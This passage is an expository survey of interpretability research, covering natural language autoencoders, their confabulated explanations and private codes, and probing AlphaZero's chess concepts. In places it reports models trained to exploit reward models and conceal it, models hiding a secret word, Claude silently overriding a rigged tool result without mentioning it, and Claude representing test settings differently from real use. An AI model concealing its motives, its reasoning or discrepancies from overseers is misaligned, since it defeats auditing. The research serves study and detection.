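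Because the edit contained the word "mouse", the push may have just made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A formula in Claude's instructions rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. This produced odd answers more often than a push in a random direction did, even though the edit did not name a number to give. However, the setup is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce Claude's original behaviour through its public interface.

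The explanations also helped researchers find a problem in Claude's training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. An analyst using a verbalizer that answers questions would have had to think of asking about the user's native language.

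The auditing benchmark was a more systematic test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had been trained on fictional documents in which reward models gave such recipes higher scores. An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to uncover the underlying motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without an autoencoder, even when they had other interpretability tools.

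The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had learned the same fictional documents. Its success therefore doesn't show whether it found the motive in the activations or in its own memory. The same problem arose with the verbalizers that answered questions about fictional people. The distinction matters less for an audit, because the knowledge came from the altered model either way. The choice of layer mattered more, since autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned the model's individual habits but never the motive behind them.

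Two later studies add evidence that the explanations contain real information. In one of them, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues studied models that had been altered and had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

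Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group, an author's native language or the period in which a book was written. With almost all of the 32 wordings, Qwen did better when it read the autoencoder's explanations than when it read the text itself. Question-answering verbalizers had mostly failed to beat a model that had only the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate when it read the text than Qwen was with either the text or the explanations. The text therefore contained the answers, and the verbalizer's training on Claude-written summaries may have taught it to report things that Qwen normally leaves out.

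### Autoencoders that start from false descriptions

If reconstruction forces explanations to be true, an autoencoder should learn to give true explanations even when the descriptions it is first trained on are poor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner that tested this. Zhang and Turner trained several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, and varied only the descriptions that Claude supplied for the starting phase.

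In one version, every description ended with the Roman senator Cato's line that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add this line to every explanation, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another version, Claude wrote the descriptions to express a love of Carthage throughout. The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9 per cent within 100 steps and 0.6 per cent within 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned Carthage, and neither praised it.

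Training can remove irrelevant material that the starting labels introduced. Zhang and Turner suggest that this happens because each explanation is limited to 150 tokens. A remark about Carthage that appears in every explanation uses up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

Removing falsehoods was much harder. Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write false descriptions. For example, Claude claimed that the craft in an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. They then compared an autoencoder that started from these false descriptions with one that started from Claude's usual guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each claim in the autoencoders' explanations was true of the text, with partial credit. Zhang and Turner call claims that are true of the text "plausible", because they may not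 describe the model's computation.

| | Started from usual guesses | Started from false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the starting phase | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the starting phase | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning slightly improved the false descriptions but made the ordinary ones less plausible.

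One reason may be that a few correct details are enough. Even when Claude was supposed to write falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. *some observations about nla explanations* suggests that the final paragraph, which discusses the last token, contributed most to the reconstruction. Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on Claude's final paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements can also be informative if they vary systematically with the text. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts, the reconstructor can learn to associate fishing villages with crafts.

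The study used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard set-up, so larger autoencoders may do better. Zhang and Turner report that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about named people, places or things and 24 per cent of those about details. That autoencoder's FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either autoencoder in the table, so FVE is a poor guide to which autoencoder makes more accurate claims.

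### Better reconstruction with more false claims

Lek and colleagues repeated the standard training on three open models and tracked how the explanations changed. As the FVE rose, so did an index of bad writing and of claims that the text contradicted or did not support. The correlation between the FVE and this index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. In explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, more than three-quarters of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

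Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant for Claude. The two studies used different models and judges, so their results don't directly conflict, but neither found that better reconstruction made explanations more truthful.

The same explanations were still useful. A language model that read only an explanation from one of the released autoencoders could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. An explanation can evidently convey a text's topic, style and direction while getting most of its details wrong.

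Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined which particulars the reconstruction needs. For each specific claim *c* in an explanation *z*, a language model changed that claim to a false alternative and left the rest alone. The reconstructor then processed both versions. Let *r* be the quality of the reconstruction, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The reconstruction depends on the claim if

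r(z) − r(z with c changed) > τ

where τ is a small threshold. The released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B had an average *r* of 0.84. Yet with τ at 0.05, its reconstructions depended on only 2.1 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. The figure was 4.2 per cent with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 per cent with a threshold of 0.10.

These percentages are lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected it only 28 per cent of the time. Other tests support the general finding. Paraphrasing the whole explanation lowered *r* only to 0.75, while blanking out its nouns, verbs and other content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor depends on the general meaning but not on most individual facts.

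Many of those facts may not be in the activation. Probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. A verbalizer that has learned from Claude to write detailed descriptions may therefore add details that the activation does not contain, and the reward does little to discourage this. Having an independent judge pick the most truthful of five explanations reduced the rate of false claims only from 74.7 to 68.8 per cent.

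### Private codes

The verbalizer could also learn to use words in a way that the reconstructor can decode but no human reader would understand. Dingeto looked for such codes in small models trained on stories from a fixed template, where the correct description of every activation is known. In each story, a named person is at a place with an object, then does an activity and finds something. Dingeto recorded the activation at a point in the text after the object but before the activity.

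In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her as being at a market with a mirror and later painting, and this explanation scored 0.94. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10, changing "mirror" by 0.11, and changing "paint" by 0.14, although the story had not yet reached the activity. Changing "Mia", which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01. The false words helped the reconstructor, so they must have carried information other than their ordinary meaning. They resemble the messages of the car-driving agents, except that they look like English.

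Codes of this kind appeared in all five ordinary training runs. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of coded words that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims still mattered, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

The evidence from real language models is mixed. Dingeto also trained an autoencoder for an ordinary Pythia-160M. The reconstruction depended on 48 per cent of the words that the verbalizer named, but only 6 per cent of them had occurred in the text. Two tests of other autoencoders found little sign of codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly after each change. These changes should have disrupted a code that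 depended on exact wording. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated language model reword the explanations from a released autoencoder. The reworded text moved the reconstruction by only 2.1 per cent of the distance to the explanation of a different activation. The models in which Dingeto found signs of codes were all small, which may explain the difference, but the tests also differed.

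### Changing the reward

One way to reduce false claims is to penalise them directly. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude compare each explanation with the text and several of the target model's continuations of it, then added Claude's score to the reward. When they added the score throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. One described an announcement of an event for students of Korean as an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". When they added the score only for the last 50 steps, accuracy improved substantially and the explanations became only slightly vaguer.

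Claude's instructions for this task were not to raise or lower the score for claims it could not check, including claims about the target model's inner state. The score therefore rewards better accounts of the text but gives no direct incentive to describe the model's processing accurately, even though understanding that processing is the main reason to read activations.

Reconstructing activations better can make explanations less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, results on every test improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces information an auditor would want with information that contributes more to the reconstruction.

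Lek and colleagues found another flaw in the reward. The reconstructor has to produce a single vector, so some kinds of partial information don't improve its guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and an explanation correctly rules out up and down. Left and right cancel out, so the expected squared distance of the best guess is still 2, and the explanation doesn't increase the reward.

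Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise using the explanation. If the noisy copy leaves open whether the activation points up or right, an explanation that rules out "up" now helps. The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted under each kind of training.

| Target model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
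|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as useful for predicting the text and the model's behaviour, but most of their claims were still unsupported. An explanation can also allow a richer reconstruction without describing what the activation does.

### Training the target model to stay readable

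Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences to improve its score, and the share of such claims did not rise. Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead. It attaches small linear classifiers to one of the model's layers and trains the model and the classifiers together to minimise

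language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

where *w* sets how much the classifiers count. Each classifier has to recover a chosen piece of content from the activation, such as whether a certain word occurred recently. The model therefore learns to keep that content where a linear probe can read it. The classifiers receive the activation directly, so there is no text in which a code could form.

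In the story models, newly trained probes could then decode the chosen facts perfectly. New verbalizers stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The language-modelling loss, which is based on the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, rose by 0.001 nats.

Dingeto then applied RECAP to Pythia-160M. With 64 chosen words, new probes detected these words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a model trained without RECAP. The loss rose by 0.010 nats, so the correct token received about 1 per cent less probability on average, but this difference was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, and the correct token received about 13 to 18 per cent less probability.

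The verbalizer benefited less than the probes did. Of the words it named, 44 per cent had occurred in the text, compared with 6 per cent without RECAP. Some of the false words still affected the reconstruction, so RECAP did not remove the signs of codes here as it had in the story models. Dingeto therefore recommends using the probes to check what the verbalizer writes. They ranked its true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. In another test, an adversary replaced true words in an explanation with the false words that least reduced the reconstruction score. This avoided about 87 per cent of the usual loss in score, but the probes still detected the false words with an AUC of 0.95, whereas without RECAP they did no better than chance.

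RECAP has other limitations. It has to be part of the target model's training, so an outside analyst can't apply it to a finished model. It also has to continue during any later training. When Dingeto removed the classifiers and trained Pythia further, most of the benefit vanished within 250 steps, although applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. For words outside the chosen set, probes on the RECAP model did no better than probes on the ordinary one.

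Someone therefore has to decide in advance what should stay readable, which is also a limitation of human-labelled concepts. A developer who did not suspect that a classifier used snow would have no reason to choose "snow". The readable content may also play no part in the model's decisions. When Dingeto replaced activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

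Denamganaï tested whether an explanation can distinguish an activation from others without describing its content accurately. The test used a released autoencoder's own reconstructor to compare explanations, and treated the verbalizer's explanation of an activation as true. The reconstructor ranked this explanation above explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the explanation above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

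Denamganaï attributes the difference to training, which never requires the verbalizer to help anyone choose between two accounts of the same activation and so gives it no incentive to include the details that would distinguish them. The false claims in this test were about the conversation, which anyone can check. The test did not cover claims about the model's own processing, which are harder to verify.

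Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld examine those claims in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* by imagining an explanation with two parts. The first part links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", which identifies where it lies among all possible activations. The second describes what the activation does, claiming that the model is about to soften some bad news. If the first part is enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the second will not change the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, will change the score only as far as the new words shift the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because they imply different changes in the model's behaviour.

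A description can be true without explaining how the model reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, it had an internal representation of Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor extracted only the reference to Texas from each description, both would receive the same score.

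The rabbit experiment is good evidence that Claude planned the rhyme, but it does not refute this argument, because the evidence comes from the intervention. Šekrst and Geld argue that editing the explanation changed what Claude wrote because the word "mouse" directed the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The researchers learned what that region does by pushing Claude's activation towards it and reading the result. They could not have learned this from the reconstruction score, which would have been just as high for a false description that pointed to the same region.

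### Reading for themes and checking the rest

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat good reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true. They recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to specific claims that recur across several tokens, which were more likely to be true in their tests. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this trend was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

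The researchers also recommend confirming important findings by another method. In one case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492, and Claude used it but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account.

Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is least available where auditors need it most. Their main example is whether Claude believes that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that explanations showed signs of this belief on 26 per cent of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The signs tended to become rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. These results are good evidence that something in Claude differs between tests and real use. But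 the same pattern would also appear if Claude represented artificial wording or the benchmark's format and had no belief about being tested. An analyst could separate the two explanations by using artificial-looking prompts that Claude has good reason to think come from real users.

Their proposals would make these gaps easier to see. Explanations would list claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does. Auditors would report how often the checkable claims are false and assume that the uncheckable ones are false at least as often. They would also test a sample of the claims about what activations do by intervening, as in the rabbit experiment.

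To test the claim that the state softens bad news, an analyst could change "soften" to "state bluntly" in the explanation and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the original claim, and she should mark it as unverified. If it changes, she can shift the target model's activation in the direction from the original reconstruction to the edited one and see whether the model's replies become blunter. Blunter replies would support the original claim, but she would still have to rule out that the edit's wording alone produced the effect, as "mouse" may have done.

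## Finding and teaching concepts that people have no labels for

A natural language autoencoder has to describe every activation in words that already exist. If a model relies on a concept that people have never named, those words may not describe it accurately. A concept probe can't help either, because nobody knows what to label. Such concepts are most likely in a system that outperforms people and did not learn from them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

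AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses these outputs to explore continuations before AlphaZero chooses a move.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network had learned concepts that people already use. They defined each concept as a formula that gives a number for any position, so nobody had to label positions by hand. Some formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written rules for qualities such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote 116 more, such as one that checks whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

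They then trained linear probes to predict these numbers from the network's activations, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts that vary by degree, they scored each probe on 30,000 other positions by r², the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect probe. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 main blocks of layers and at many points during its million training steps.

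For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so neither the input nor random layers can explain their later success. From about 32,000 training steps onwards, accuracy rose steeply over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. After 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth block onwards predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an r² above 0.75, according to a longer version of the paper that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) had released under the same title. Some concepts, including several about pawns, were hard to recover anywhere in the network.

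AlphaZero's evaluations also resembled human ones. McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's estimate of the outcome from the difference between the two sides' counts of each kind of piece. The fitted weights approached the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. The weights for mobility and king safety grew substantially only later in training. A superhuman system therefore learned to represent much of what chess players know without seeing any human games.

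AlphaZero shared these concepts with people but still played differently from them, and its training runs also differed from one another. In one well-known opening, two training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, while two other runs strongly favoured a different reply. Expert players consider the two replies equally good.

The longer version also warns that a probe may have learned something that only correlates with its concept. This is difficult to test in chess by changing the position, because the concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen shields its own king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

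Some of the largest errors revealed a difference between Stockfish's formula and AlphaZero's network. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures because its search may stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its formula doesn't need to account for them.

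The human concepts mostly matched what the first half of the network encoded. Probes for threats and for imbalances between the two sides' pieces became less accurate in later layers. McGrath and colleagues also used an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in activations without labels, but could not explain most of the patterns it found in later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy and its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations, but accuracy may also fall because a network discards a human concept after using it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

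### Comparing chosen and rejected lines of play

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The journal version (2025) first compares activations from AlphaZero's own games with those from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. This small difference suggested where to search.

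The researchers concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search considers many lines, or sequences of moves and replies. At each step *t*, the network produces an activation z⁺ₜ in the line that AlphaZero chose and z⁻ₜ in a line that it rejected. The researchers look for a non-zero vector *v* that satisfies

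v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step, and they favour vectors in which most entries are zero. The concept is then at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the rejected one. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, one for pressure on the enemy king and one for space on the other side of the board.

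| Line | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Rejected line A | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Rejected line B | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The comparison with line A alone fits both (0, 1), which means more space, and (−1, 0), which means less pressure. Line B rules out "less pressure" because the chosen line has more pressure than line B at both steps. Schut and colleagues likewise compare each chosen line with several rejected ones, including some that branch off later. The numbers in the real network have no such names, and the researchers do not need names to find *v*.

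### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many vectors found this way apply to only one position or correspond to something people already know. The teachability filter keeps a concept only if another network can learn it from example positions, in which the chosen line again has more of the concept than a rejected one.

The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero's network. Schut and colleagues pick the latest version that agrees with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's test positions. They train it to imitate the finished network's move probabilities on some examples and test it on others. As a control, they train the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

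In the reported results, students learned a concept faster from its examples than from random positions. Those examples also led to more improvement on random positions, so they taught some general skill too.

The novelty filter rebuilds each vector from *k* directions found in human games, and again from *k* directions found in AlphaZero's games. A concept passes if the error with the human directions is larger for every *k* tested.

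The selection for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000. The novelty filter compares games, though, so a plan that grandmasters know but rarely play could also pass.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player was tested on three or four concepts and first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. The player then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to the players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

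| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. If teaching had no effect and scores that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten changed scores would rise about one time in 18. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

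The study also had no group of players who practised without being taught these concepts. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers think this is less likely with champions, because they routinely look for unusual ideas. The network experiment included a control with random positions, and a similar control for people would help separate learning a concept from learning to expect surprising moves.

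One puzzle shows what a player might learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker. This allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later, a trade that chess players normally avoid. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before teaching and two of four afterwards.

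Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They caution that this description may not capture it fully. They also measured how the vector related to labelled concepts and found links to "space" and "recapture". People can therefore learn from the examples without a label, but they need human concepts to describe what they learned. A higher score also doesn't show that a player chose the move for AlphaZero's reason.

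### Sparse autoencoders and the naming step

A sparse autoencoder extracts many candidate concepts at once. It is a small network that rewrites each activation *h* as a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each *d* is a direction in activation space, usually of length 1, and *W*, *b* and *c* are also learned. In its basic form, training minimises

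‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part of this sum rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The calculation uses no human labels, so the autoencoder can find a direction that nobody would have thought to probe for.

The result is a numbered list of unnamed features. To use these features in an explanation, people usually name each one after the inputs that activate it most, as researchers did for the features Claude uses to add numbers. Language models can automate the naming, as they do for neurons, but the names still come from human vocabulary.

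Suppose feature 512 in an image classifier activates strongly on snow and half as strongly on white sand. The 20 images that activate it most all show snow, so an analyst names it "snow". When the classifier labels a husky on a beach as a wolf, she explains that it relied on snow, although there is none in the picture. The name misleads the reader, but the measurement is still valid, because deleting feature 512 would lower the wolf score by the same amount whatever she had called it.

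Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the "sentiment neuron", a single neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017. Its value correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the name is reasonable at first glance, but argue that it encourages readers to assume the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment, even in cases nobody has tested. They would give the machine's concept its own word, to remind researchers that it probably differs from the human concept in ways not yet discovered.

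### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin such words more generally. They accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept at length, but compare this to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. A word is shorter and can combine with others. For example, suppose a model's idea of a "good" answer matches a person's except that it favours long answers. With a word for the model's idea, the person can ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short.

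Researchers can teach a language model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only that token's embedding. The training data pairs requests containing the word with both responses that show the intended behaviour and responses that do not. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to capture what Google's Gemma rates as a good response. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good, the average was 3.2. One of those answers refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, which fits Gemma's tendency to give refusals low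 scores. The researchers could learn something about Gemma's standard by reading what the word produced, without first defining it themselves.

Later experiments asked models to define the new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma 3 4B words for seven behaviours, then asked it what each word meant. Its training had not included any definitions. To test an answer, they replaced the new word in the request with the model's synonym or with a longer description, which another model had compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. They measured how much of the gap each version closed,

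(score with the wording − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
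| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma's own descriptions often worked nearly as well as the new words. This test judges a description by its effect on the model, but an effective description can still be inaccurate. The description for "wrong answers" was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful and to reply with random words or strings of characters. It produced even higher scores for wrongness than the training examples, although writing nonsense is different from answering incorrectly.

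Some words that worked on the model made little sense to people. In an informal trial, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that they had trained to produce one-sentence answers, and one suggestion was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. A reader who relied on the word's ordinary meaning would misunderstand its effect on the model.

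In these seven cases, people had chosen the behaviour, so the experiments tested whether a word can convey a known concept. The researchers used another word, closer to a machine concept, to ask Gemma for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. With the word, 66.7 per cent of responses met this standard, compared with 28.1 per cent when the researchers instead put five examples in the prompt. The word gave them some control over a quality that would be hard to describe, but a person can use it successfully without knowing what makes a response probable.

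Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge this limit. People can refer to a concept without understanding it, and the three think a new word succeeds only if its meaning lies just beyond what its users already know. Schut and colleagues chose world champions for this reason, and even they did not improve on five of the 13 concepts. All 13 had already passed a filter that removed almost all candidate vectors. Some of the rejected vectors were probably noise, but others may have influenced AlphaZero's play in ways that are hard to teach.

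A concept that people can't learn therefore remains unexplained, even if it has a name. Researchers could still record when its vector is active, remove it and measure how AlphaZero's moves change. They would then know how much the program depends on the concept, but they still couldn't explain the concept to a chess player.
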